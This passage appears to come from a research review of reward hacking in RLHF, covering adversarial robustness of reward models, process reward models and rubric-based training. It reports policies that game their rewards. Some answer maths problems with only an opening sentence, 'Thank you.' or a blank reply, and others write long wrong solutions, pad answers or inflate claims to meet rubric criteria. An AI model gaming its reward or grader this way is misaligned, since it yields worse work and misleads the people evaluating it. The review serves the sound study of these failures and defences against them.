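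Exploitation spread between domains. A hacker trained only on code gaming raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and one trained only on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. The defense also spread, but less evenly. An auditor trained on length bias cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, and one trained on sycophancy cut the average length from 347 tokens to 178.

An auditor trained on sycophancy also lowered code gaming, from 61.3% to 48.2%, but the KL penalty included in the auditing runs may explain the whole drop. The starting rates in this test match those for Llama-2-7B, on which a KL penalty alone lowered code gaming to 47.9%. Auditors transferred to or from the coding task were also poor at detecting exploits. Given one genuine response and one exploit, they rated the genuine one higher only 55% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

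### Whether repeated human feedback is enough

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Gleave argued that many plans for aligning AI would fail because they rely on helper models that the main model can exploit. One objection is that weak robustness only makes RLHF less sample-efficient, so developers need more human labels to get the same result.

The objection depends on developers continuing to collect labels during training. When the policy finds an exploit, it appears in responses that people compare, and their labels correct the reward model. The policy then finds another exploit, and the cycle repeats. The reward model only has to be right about what the current policy writes, not about every possible text, and each batch of labels makes it safe to optimize a little further. A KL penalty helps by making the policy change more slowly between batches.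 If larger models also learn more from each label, the problem should shrink over time. At worst, the policy would move from one exploit to the next and be useless.

Correcting the reward model while the policy is being trained could require an unmanageable number of labels. Suppose ten quirks of style can each be present or absent, and any combination of them earns undeserved reward. Ten corrections are enough if each teaches the reward model to ignore one quirk wherever it occurs, but it could take 1,023 if each fixes only the exact combination that people saw. Deliberate adversarial training has left models in other fields vulnerable, so there is little reason to expect corrections made incidentally during policy training to generalize better.

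A policy may also find exploits faster than people can correct them. This matters less when RLHF mainly brings out abilities the model already has, because a short run is enough. Teaching a new ability takes many more updates, so developers must either pay for many more labels or let the policy train longer on each version of the reward model. More labels don't help if people can't recognize the exploit, which becomes more likely as responses get harder to judge.

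There is also disagreement about whether temporary exploitation does lasting damage. The optimistic view is that it wastes some training and later labels undo it, while others worry that rewarding bad behavior even briefly could teach the policy something that later training hides instead of removing. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, code gaming spread to sycophancy, which shows that exploitation can have side effects elsewhere but not that correction fails to reverse them. Developers could avoid the question by returning the policy to its last checkpoint after each correction and repeating that part of the training with the new reward model. The amount of extra training would roughly measure how much the reward model's weakness sets training back.

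Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe repeated feedback as a game. One player chooses a reward model and the other chooses a policy for which the reward model's prediction is as far as possible from the true reward:

min over reward models, max over policies, of |true reward − predicted reward|

They argue that iterated RLHF is already a form of this game, since the policy finds errors and people's labels correct them. The match isn't exact, because the player in the game looks for the largest error, whereas an ordinary policy looks for the highest score. A terrible response that deserves −5 but scores 0.5 has an error of 5.5, yet a policy that can score 1 with a good answer won't favor it. Labeling the policy's own responses therefore corrects errors that are doing damage now, but may miss errors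 that a later policy would find.

Dann and colleagues tested the approach on simulators for physical control tasks, not on language models. They trained some simulators on data collected by searching for the simulator's errors, and others on data from a policy seeking ordinary reward, as in iterated RLHF. They then trained new policies entirely inside the finished simulators. These policies came close to the best possible real performance on all four tasks with the error-seeking data, but failed on three of them with the ordinary data.

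This favors the reply, because correcting only the current policy's behavior left errors that a new policy encountered. But the new policies received no further corrections, as they would have in iterated RLHF, and the two simulators also used different training losses.

### Distrusting scores that a small change would reverse

The attacks on reward models described so far alter a response. Another approach is to alter the reward model slightly and check whether it still rewards the policy for the same response. If it doesn't, the original reward may reflect chance in how the reward model was trained.

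Ensembles, which penalize disagreement between several reward models, were an early way to test whether robustness reduces reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eisenstein and colleagues found policies still exploited features that every member of an ensemble favored. Ono and colleagues introduce SignCert-PO, which needs only one reward model.

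One method protects the direction of each policy update. In many training algorithms, the update depends on a response's advantage, which is its score minus the average score of responses to the same prompt. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so a reward model error that reverses the sign trains the policy in the wrong direction.

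SignCert-PO calculates how far the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to move to reverse the sign. For a response with advantage a, whose hidden state lies at distance d from the group's average hidden state, that distance is

radius = |a| / d

The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is the size of the error to guard against. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.6, and their hidden states are at distances 3 and 12 from the average, which gives radii of 0.2 and 0.05. With ε at 0.1, the multipliers are 0.5 and −1, so the update reinforces the first response half as strongly and makes the second, more unusual one less likely.

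Ono and colleagues describe this as giving fragile responses less weight, but it also reverses many updates. They set ε so that a chosen share of each batch (40% in one set of runs) has a radius below ε, and every response in that share gets a negative multiplier.

The method was tested with gold rewards on the summarization dataset TL;DR and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The table shows how often the policy's response got a higher gold reward than one written by a person.

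| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7% | 27.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary training | 21.0% | 66.9% | 89.9% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 81.8% | 38.3% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

On AlpacaFarm, ordinary training made the 1.5-billion-parameter policy worse, while SignCert-PO improved it. With the same model on TL;DR, SignCert-PO made no difference, and a rival method that keeps the policy near well-supported responses reached 78.3%. For Pythia 1B, stopping ordinary training early would not have matched SignCert-PO, because the highest gold reward at any point in ordinary training was below SignCert-PO's final one. But when the researchers cut β to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with both methods. They also chose every method's settings using the gold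 reward, which a developer normally wouldn't have.

These gains don't show that a reward model's robustness carries over to training, because SignCert-PO leaves the reward model unchanged and attacks on it would succeed as often as before. In a more relevant side experiment, the researchers added random noise to the reward model's input embeddings and checked whether each response's advantage kept its sign. Responses with a larger radius kept their sign more often, with a rank correlation of 0.67, and their signs also agreed more often with the gold reward. So the signs that small input changes could flip were also more likely to be wrong, as one would expect if robustness and correctness go together.

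The size of the advantage could explain this more simply, though. The radius is proportional to the advantage, and a response that scores far above or below its group is both harder to flip and more likely to be correctly placed. Comparing responses with equal advantages would show whether fragility adds any information. The noise was also random, which is a much easier test than changes chosen by an attacker.

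### Lowering the scores that data do not support

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do change the reward model. Their method, PET, takes a finished reward model and fine-tunes it to minimize

preference loss + 0.1 × (average score of best-of-64 responses − average score of reference responses)

At each step, PET takes the response that the current reward model scores highest out of 64 samples and lowers its score relative to that of a response from the fine-tuned starting model, without checking whether the chosen response is bad. It relies on the preference loss to keep the scores of good responses up, because lowering them would make the reward model fit the recorded preferences less well. Scores that the preference data don't support fall. PET thus protects against overestimating what a policy can achieve, and the attack used in training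 is best-of-n sampling.

The researchers then trained Pythia 1B policies on TL;DR. A language-model judge compared the results with human summaries:

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the penalty, changing the reward model raised the win rate from 7.2% to 40.8%. If robustness means resistance to best-of-n search, this is good evidence that it transfers to training. The correction also held far beyond the range of the attack, since best-of-64 sampling can produce a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 and the policy ended at 114. Such a large divergence also makes it unlikely that the new reward model was only keeping the policy close to the starting model.

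The practical gain was much smaller, because an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did almost as well. Xu and colleagues' policy won between 50.1% and 72.0% of head-to-head comparisons with six other approaches, including the starting model. Its advantage was clearer on IMDB, where policies had to continue a film review positively and the model that supplied the preference labels also scored the results. Their policy scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary training with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO.

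Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling with a pessimistic reward model performs nearly as well as with any other reward model, if the preference data cover the responses that the other model would choose. Their bound on the shortfall shrinks as the square root of the number of comparisons grows, but it also contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible score. For scores between −5 and 5, this factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is useful only with an enormous dataset. The proof also assumes that the preference labels follow the true reward.

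### Planning for the worst reward that fits the proxy

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behavior. Many possible true rewards have the same correlation, r, with a given proxy, so they train the policy to do as well as possible on whichever of these rewards gives it the lowest score.

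Rescale the proxy so that its scores on the starting policy's responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let P be the trained policy's average proxy score, and let χ² be its chi-squared divergence from the starting policy, which is the average squared ratio of their probabilities, taken over the starting policy's responses, minus 1. With the true reward on the same scale, the guaranteed improvement is

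r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

Suppose r = 0.4 and the policy reaches P = 1. If χ² is also 1, the smallest value possible for that P, the second term is zero and true reward must rise by at least 0.4. χ² takes this value when the policy changes each response's probability in proportion to its score. If χ² is 2, the lower bound is 0.4 − 0.92 = −0.52, so true reward might fall. The penalty therefore applies only to changes in the policy that the proxy's scores don't account for. Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method, ORPO, penalizes the whole divergence.

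Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy makes rare responses common. In the earlier example, the probability of gibberish rose from one in a trillion to 99%. The resulting policy has a KL divergence of about 27, while the square root of its χ² divergence is about a million.

To apply the penalty, the algorithm trains a second network to estimate how much more likely each output is under the current policy than under the starting one. This estimate can also be wrong. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that ORPO's network had not been trained enough, so policies still visited situations that the starting policy never reached. Training the network longer reduced these visits.

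They tested the method in five environments, including traffic control, glucose monitoring and an RLHF task with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward. It achieved better worst-case reward than ORPO and remained competitive on true reward. On the RLHF task, an ensemble improved true reward only slightly over the starting policy and had a lower worst-case reward than the new method. The worst-case comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because the method maximizes worst-case reward.

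This is another way to reduce reward hacking, and it leaves the reward model unchanged. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest combining it with a better reward model, which would raise r. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy reward falls from 2.3 at r = 0.4 to 0.5 at r = 0.9, so a better proxy would let the policy move much further from the starting policy. But r depends only on the starting policy's responses. Training a reward model to reject gibberish that the starting policy almost never writes would therefore barely change r, and so would barely change the guarantee.

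## Reward models that resist attacks but are still exploited

In *Reward Under Attack*, one reward model's resistance to an adversarial attack did not carry over to training. The study compared two process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The researchers altered solutions in fixed ways, searched for tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, and then trained policies using the scores as rewards. The tokens fooled only one of the models, but policies exploited both, and they exploited the resistant one faster.

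### Results under attack and in training

The reward models differ in how they turn step scores into a score for the whole solution. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so the overall score is its last estimate. Because Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B detects the first mistake, its overall score is the lowest step score.

Qwen did better on most of the fixed changes. Rewording, lengthening, shortening or reordering a solution changed either model's average score by at most 0.04. When the researchers inserted a false assumption into a solution, Qwen's average score fell by 0.78, while that of the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model fell by only 0.15. Changing the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer fitted it lowered Qwen's average by 0.85 and Skywork's by 0.45. The paper's results for solutions paired with an unrelated question are inconsistent.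 According to the text, Skywork penalized the mismatch and Qwen mostly missed it, but in the reported averages Qwen's scores fell further.

For the token attack, the researchers took eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition. They used gradients to find one sequence of up to 100 tokens that would raise the average score of all eight. For the training test, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems with the process reward model's scores as its only reward.

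| Reward model | Score of flawed solutions | Score with 100 added tokens | Policy's reward in training | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | 0.24 | 0.95 | Above 0.8 | 3–4% at most |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.29 | 0.35 | Not tested | – |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 0% |

The tokens that fooled the small Skywork model were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". They also raised the average score from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight solutions to problems from the following year. The same search lowered Qwen's scores.

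During training, the policy raised Skywork's reward from about 0.1 to above 0.8 by writing long, elaborate, wrong solutions. Qwen's reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps. By then the policy answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step".

### Why an empty answer scores well

Scoring a solution by its worst step is a major reason for both of Qwen's results. If the steps of a flawed solution score 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3, the solution scores 0.1. Each step's score depends only on the text up to that point, so an attacker who adds a fifth step scoring 0.95 doesn't change the other four scores or the minimum. Under last-step scoring, the same addition would raise the solution's score from 0.3 to 0.95.

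Tokens at the end would therefore have been useless against Qwen, so the researchers inserted them between the question and the solution, where they could influence every step. Even there, a sequence has to raise the worst step's score without pushing another step's score below it. The researchers think this is why the attack failed.

But if the policy stops after the first step, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Under worst-step scoring, a further step can lower the score if it contains a mistake, but it can never raise it. The opening sentence contains no error because it makes no mathematical claim, so a model that looks for errors is correct to score it 1.0.

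Other scoring rules lead to other exploits. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) added up the step scores, as reinforcement learning normally does, and training collapsed at its 25th step. The policy had learned to write high-scoring remarks about how to approach the problem without solving it. *ScalePRM* (2025) gave the average step score a weight of 40% in the reward, and the number of steps per solution rose steadily. Averaging encourages this because trivial steps can raise the score. For example, if a solution's two real steps score 0.9 and 0.2, adding eight trivial steps that score 1.0 raises its average from 0.55 to 0.91.

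### How much of Skywork's reward was style

To find out what the Skywork policy had learned, the researchers reworded its solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. This lowered their average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The starting model's solutions had averaged 0.246, so rewording removed 43% of the gain from training. The researchers attribute that share to style.

The test lacks a control because the paper does not report rewording the starting model's solutions. If rewording lowers every solution's score somewhat, the 43% figure is too high. In the fixed tests, Skywork lost only 0.02 on average from rewording, but those tests used the 7-billion-parameter version and ordinary solutions, whereas the policy was trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter version. If the smaller version is equally stable on ordinary text, then its scores are sensitive to wording only after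 a policy has optimized the wording, and tests of paraphrase robustness on ordinary responses would miss that.

Most of the other 57%, the reward that survived rewording, was probably undeserved too, because the policy's accuracy on its training problems hardly moved. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had the same Skywork model pick the best of 16 solutions, which gave an average accuracy of 66.5% over four benchmarks. When they hid the question from the reward model, accuracy was still 66.1%, compared with 64.4% without any selection. Changing the numbers in the question disturbed the scores much more than removing the question. The model seems to respond largely to whether the text is consistent, so it may have rewarded long wrong solutions that were consistent.

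### How far to trust the contrast

*Reward Under Attack* does not test whether hardening a reward model reduces hacking, because neither reward model had gone through adversarial training. Skywork and Qwen also differ in what they predict and how their step scores combine, and any of these differences could explain the training results. The two Skywork models would have made a cleaner comparison because they share a scoring rule and the larger one mostly resisted the tokens, but the researchers did not train a policy on the larger model.

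Qwen may also be less resistant than these results suggest. The search was meant to raise the score, but its best results with 1, 50 and 100 tokens were 0.36, 0.35 and 0.44, well below the 0.66 that the solutions scored with nothing added. An effective search should at least have found something harmless to insert, such as a line break. The search may have worked badly on this model, possibly because of gradient masking. Chance could also have affected the results, since the test used eight solutions and one random seed.

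Even a perfect result would have covered only attacks that add tokens to a flawed solution without otherwise changing it, whereas the policy could write anything. An attacker allowed to write the whole response could have tried the opening sentence, which would have succeeded. A much simpler test that cut each solution off after its first step would also have found this exploit.

The problems were also too hard. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so an accuracy of 3–4% is about one problem, and the policy had almost no correct solutions to learn from. Suppose Qwen scores a correct solution 0.95 and a flawed one 0.1. A policy that is right 4% of the time averages 0.13 when it tries to solve the problem and 1.0 when it writes the opening sentence instead. A policy that is right 90% of the time averages about 0.87, so switching to the opening sentence would still raise its reward, but by much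 less.

Cheng and colleagues' experiment fits this. They trained stronger policies on about 8,000 easier problems, using a smooth approximation of the worst-step rule. With rewards from the process reward model alone, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B over five benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 49.3% at its best checkpoint. Reward hacking still occurred at step 270, when the reward rose sharply and correctness collapsed. The policy began replying with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model scores each step as it arrives, so the score cannot reflect whether more steps will follow.

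Benchmark tests and selection among many answers had not revealed this weakness. The reward model had the best published score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. When it chose among 1,024 answers per problem on the MATH benchmark, accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. Even 1,024 samples would rarely include the exploit, because an ordinary model almost never answers a mathematics question with "Thank you."

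Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, repeated the setup with three random seeds and two reward models built from the same language model and the same solutions. One learned from human labels for each step, and the other learned without human labels, from a language model's probabilities about where the errors were. They were equally good at picking the best of eight answers, with average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1%. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with the human-labeled reward model, it began sending blank replies after about 30 updates. With the other reward model, it took about 100 updates to settle on writing one correct opening step and stopping, for which it received a reward between 0.94 and 0.99.

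Gadetsky and colleagues then trained a third reward model by the ordinary method, but on labels from the unsupervised model. This time the policy put its whole solution into one long step. The type of exploit therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method. In all three exploits, the worst-step rule has at most one step to score.

The rule doesn't always lead to collapse, however. Two policies already specialized in mathematics finished all 532 updates on the unsupervised reward model without any sign of hacking, and did at least as well as policies trained on correct final answers. Checking some final answers doesn't reliably prevent collapse. Cheng and colleagues checked them for a tenth of the problems, which prevented the collapse and raised average accuracy to 53.3%. But when Gadetsky and colleagues added the same check to the human-labeled reward model, every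 policy still collapsed, one of them earlier than without the check.

### A rubric that rewards more claims

Outside mathematics, many developers now replace the single score with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. A language model, called the verifier, decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This method makes it possible to separate two kinds of error that a single score combines, although it does not use a reward model fitted to preferences.

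In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models scored the same responses with the same rubrics, so any gap between the panel's scores and the verifier's came from the verifier's mistakes.

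Every 25 updates, the researchers took the criteria that the policy had newly won credit for and calculated the share, by weight, that all three judges on the panel rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The weak verifier often accepted half of a two-part requirement or credited a point that the response had only implied. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

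A better verifier did not fix everything. On medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong verifier to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts. The same three judges, without the rubric, preferred the starting model on 78.4%. They rated the responses on scales from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
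| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as three symptoms or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. On a rubric with nine facts to include and one criterion against false statements, all equally weighted, a short, accurate answer with three of the facts would score 4 out of 10. A long answer with six of the facts and two falsehoods would score 6.

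The policy's responses grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. As a policy met more of the "contains something" criteria on a given prompt, it made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false ones (0.20), but the share of its claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). Mahmoud and colleagues note that these correlations don't establish the cause.

A second rubric would not have caught the problem. On questions from HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by doctors, the policy's score rose from 0.212 to 0.308, while the overall rating from the judges without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

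The 78.4% figure needs some caution because other instructions to the judges without a rubric might have produced a smaller gap. Those judges were told to rank a long list containing several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which is a reasonable standard for medical advice but describes the trained policy's weakness almost exactly. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one policy per setting.

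*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar pattern in every seed. In clinical consultations, training raised rubric coverage by 5 points but lowered appropriateness, which the reward did not include, by 28 points. The trained policy also wrote four times as much as the untrained model. Two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's consultations, one of them in nearly every pair. But the judges disagreed about which model was better in science, and both preferred the trained policy in dialogue and writing, so rubric training doesn't always make answers worse.

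### Fragile scoring and a mis-specified target

Every reward follows some rule, such as "find the worst step" or "count the criteria met". Call the score that a faultless grader would give under that rule the target. The error in a reward then has two parts:

score − quality = (score − target) + (target − quality)

Scoring is fragile when a reward model's score is far from its target, and the target is mis-specified when it is far from the actual quality of the response. Skywork is supposed to predict success, but it gave 0.8 to solutions that nearly always failed, so almost all of the error came from fragile scoring. Qwen gave 1.0 to a sentence with no mistakes. Its target was also 1.0 but the quality was 0, so all of the error came from the mis-specified target.

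| Case | What the rule asks | Correct answer | Where the error lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, long wrong solutions | Will this solution succeed? | Almost always no | Scoring |
| Qwen, opening sentence | Is every step free of mistakes? | Yes | Target |
| Rubric with the weak verifier | Does the response meet the criteria? | Often no | Mostly scoring |
| Rubric with the strong verifier | Does the response meet the criteria? | Usually yes | Mostly target |

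Having a more careful grader apply the same rule to the same responses can help distinguish fragile scoring from a faulty target. If the score falls, the scoring was fragile. If the score holds and people or independent judges still think the response is bad, the target is at fault. *OPD Before RL* (2026) applied this test to a policy that had learned to claim its responses satisfied the rubric when they lacked the required derivation. The researchers regraded the responses with instructions to ignore such claims and quote supporting text, and the scores fell.

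Adversarial training can reduce only the first part, because it trains the reward model to keep to its labels when someone alters the text. A reward model trained on human preferences has the recorded preferences as its target, so the user ratings that favored flattery in GPT-4o were a fault in the target. Experiments with a gold reward can't show such faults, so they can make a robust reward model look more protective than it would be with real preferences.

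More reliable scoring can still help when the target is wrong. With the strong verifier, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 on medical questions, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 on science questions. However, the strong verifier was more accurate, not adversarially trained. The fault in the rubric remained, much as correcting the gibberish in the earlier three-response example left a policy that wrote padded answers.

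Repairing a target means changing what the reward measures. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) splits each response into units and calculates its precision, the share of units that are both necessary and factually correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and rubric coverage, which is low if either is low. With equal weights, a response with 80% coverage and 90% precision scores 0.85, and one with 90% coverage and 50% precision scores 0.64. Coverage alone would rank the second response higher. A grader can misjudge which units are necessary and correct, so the new target still depends on a grader that the policy can't easily fool.

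## Separating less exploitation from slower learning and misled judges

A policy trained on a hardened reward model can score better for reasons that have little to do with robustness. The hardened reward model may have changed the policy less, so exploitation had not yet begun when the researchers evaluated the policy. The extra training may have made the reward model better at ranking ordinary responses. Or the policy may be no better, because the judge or gold reward used to rate it shares the reward model's weaknesses.

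### Slower learning

A policy learns from differences between scores. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write, the updates are small, and both the proxy reward and true quality change slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures these differences with reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt.

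Suppose a policy gives the right and wrong answers about the South African president equally often. An ordinary reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4, for a reward variance of 0.16, while a hardened one scores them 0.9 and 0.7, for a variance of 0.01. Both rank the answers correctly, but without a KL penalty the policy would take four times as long to reach any given probability of answering correctly when trained on the hardened one.

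Razin and colleagues prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward, proxy or true, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by 16 therefore multiplies this minimum time by about 2.5. The bound does not depend on the reward model's accuracy, so training with a model that ranks every pair correctly can still be arbitrarily slow.

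They tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as the gold reward. One of their proxies was the gold reward with its scores squeezed together, which kept every ranking correct but cut the variance. The policy learned more slowly from this proxy than from less accurate reward models. Across the runs, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in gold reward after one pass through the prompts. Accuracy on the starting policy's responses correlated at −0.28, partly because the set included the squeezed reward. With longer training, the less accurate proxies lost their advantage because the gold reward leveled off sooner under them and could fall.

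Hardening could plausibly flatten a reward model's scores, because it trains the model to score similar texts similarly, and a policy's responses to one prompt are often similar. In the invented example below, both policies follow the same path, given by Gao and colleagues' formula with a = 1 and b = 0.5, but the policy trained with the hardened reward model moves only a quarter as far per step, measured in KL divergence.

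| Steps | Ordinary: KL | Ordinary: gold reward | Hardened: KL | Hardened: gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 4 | 1.31 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 160 | 16 | 1.23 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 640 | 64 | −0.32 | 16 | 1.23 |

At step 640 the hardened reward model looks far better, but its policy learns more slowly, taking about 296 steps to reach its peak instead of 74. At a KL divergence of 16, both policies have a gold reward of 1.23, and the policy trained with the hardened model would fall to −0.32 at step 2,560. Slower learning can also make hardening look worse, since a comparison at step 40 would have favored the ordinary reward model.

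Saving checkpoints throughout training and plotting gold reward against KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues did, can separate less exploitation from slower learning. If hardening the reward model only slows the policy down, the curves for the hardened and ordinary reward models will coincide. If hardening prevents exploitation, the hardened model's curve will be higher, at least past the ordinary curve's peak. Comparing the highest gold reward each run reaches is a cruder check, which works because slower learning alone can't raise the peak.

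Bukharin and colleagues reported their results by training step. Policies trained with Adv-RM took longer to start declining, but slower learning could also explain that delay. Their slightly higher peak is weak evidence of something more than slower learning. Tamber and colleagues compared policies at equal β, which does not make the KL divergence equal. Still, their judge's scores are evidence against slower learning as the only explanation.

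Comparing policies at equal KL isn't perfect either. If a policy learns to open every answer with a harmless phrase that it used to write 1% of the time, its KL divergence rises by about 4.6 nats while its quality stays the same. A second control would avoid this problem by flattening the ordinary reward model until its reward variance matches the hardened model's. If a policy trained on the flattened model lasts as long before its quality declines, robustness wasn't needed to explain the delay.

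### Why normalizing rewards helps only partly

Scaling up a flat reward increases its variance, since multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c². However, Razin and colleagues had already put all their reward models on a common scale, and the variance still ranged from 0.11 to 0.63. Normalizing sets the overall spread of a reward model's scores, but much of that spread may come from differences between prompts or from responses that the policy rarely writes. Neither helps the policy choose between its usual responses.

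Scaling up the rewards also magnifies noise. Training estimates each update from a few sampled responses, and when the reward variance is low, chance differences between the samples can outweigh the signal. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling the rewards didn't change the trends.

Many algorithms instead normalize within each batch, including the one Tamber and colleagues used. This evens out the average size of the updates but not how they are spread over prompts. If a hardened reward model scores responses 0.8 apart on one prompt and 0.1 apart on another, dividing both gaps by the same number leaves the first prompt with eight times the influence. The policy would then learn slowly on the prompts where hardening had flattened the scores. Normalizing by batch would also cancel a uniform flattening of the control's scores, so the experimenter would have to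 lower the learning rate or flatten the scores only on chosen prompts.

### Better ranking of ordinary responses

Comparing policies at the same KL divergence doesn't control for the reward model's accuracy. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained on more accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. A hardened reward model that had only become more accurate on ordinary text would therefore also produce a higher curve of gold reward against KL divergence.

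Hardening usually adds training examples, and more examples can improve accuracy whether or not they are adversarial. A fair control would be a reward model trained on the same number of extra pairs, for the same prompts and with equally reliable labels, but with pairs that the ordinary reward model already ranks correctly. The experimenter would then pick versions of the hardened and control models with equal accuracy and train policies on both.

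Bukharin and colleagues' comparison of Adv-RM with RRM, which borrows responses from other prompts, is a partial control of this kind. They added borrowed pairs amounting to two, three and five times the original dataset, compared with about 1,000 pairs from the attacker, and training with Adv-RM was still more stable. The amount of extra data therefore can't explain the result. But borrowed responses are off-topic and the attacker's are often gibberish or repetition, so the two sets of pairs differ in content as well as in whether an attacker searched for them.

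Equal accuracy also has to mean accuracy on the responses that the policy writes. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of the starting policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset written by other models. Three of them show how much the choice of test matters:

| Share of prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Reward variance |
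|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |

The first two reward models score about the same on UltraFeedback but differ by more than five points on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with high accuracy on other models' text and low accuracy on the policy's tended to cause reward hacking. Two reward models matched on a public benchmark could therefore still differ widely in accuracy on the policy's responses, which matters more for reward hacking.

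The policy's responses also change during training, so the experimenter should measure accuracy on samples from several stages. This takes much more effort when people supply the labels than when a gold reward does. It is better to match the reward models' accuracy on early samples. If the hardened model is more accurate on responses from a policy that has begun to hack, that may be the robustness being tested, and matching accuracy on those later samples would hide it.

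### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

Even a small gain in benchmark accuracy from hardening could explain a better policy if benchmark accuracy strongly predicted policy quality, but the evidence for that link is mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

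Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the benchmark harder and had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide to how well a reward model works in best-of-n sampling.

The benchmark was a much poorer guide for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies on 17 reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Low-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that direct preference optimization achieved. Quality dropped sharply when the reward model had started from a different language model than the policy, even if it was near the top of the benchmark. Training the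 reward model on different prompts from the policy also lowered policy quality.

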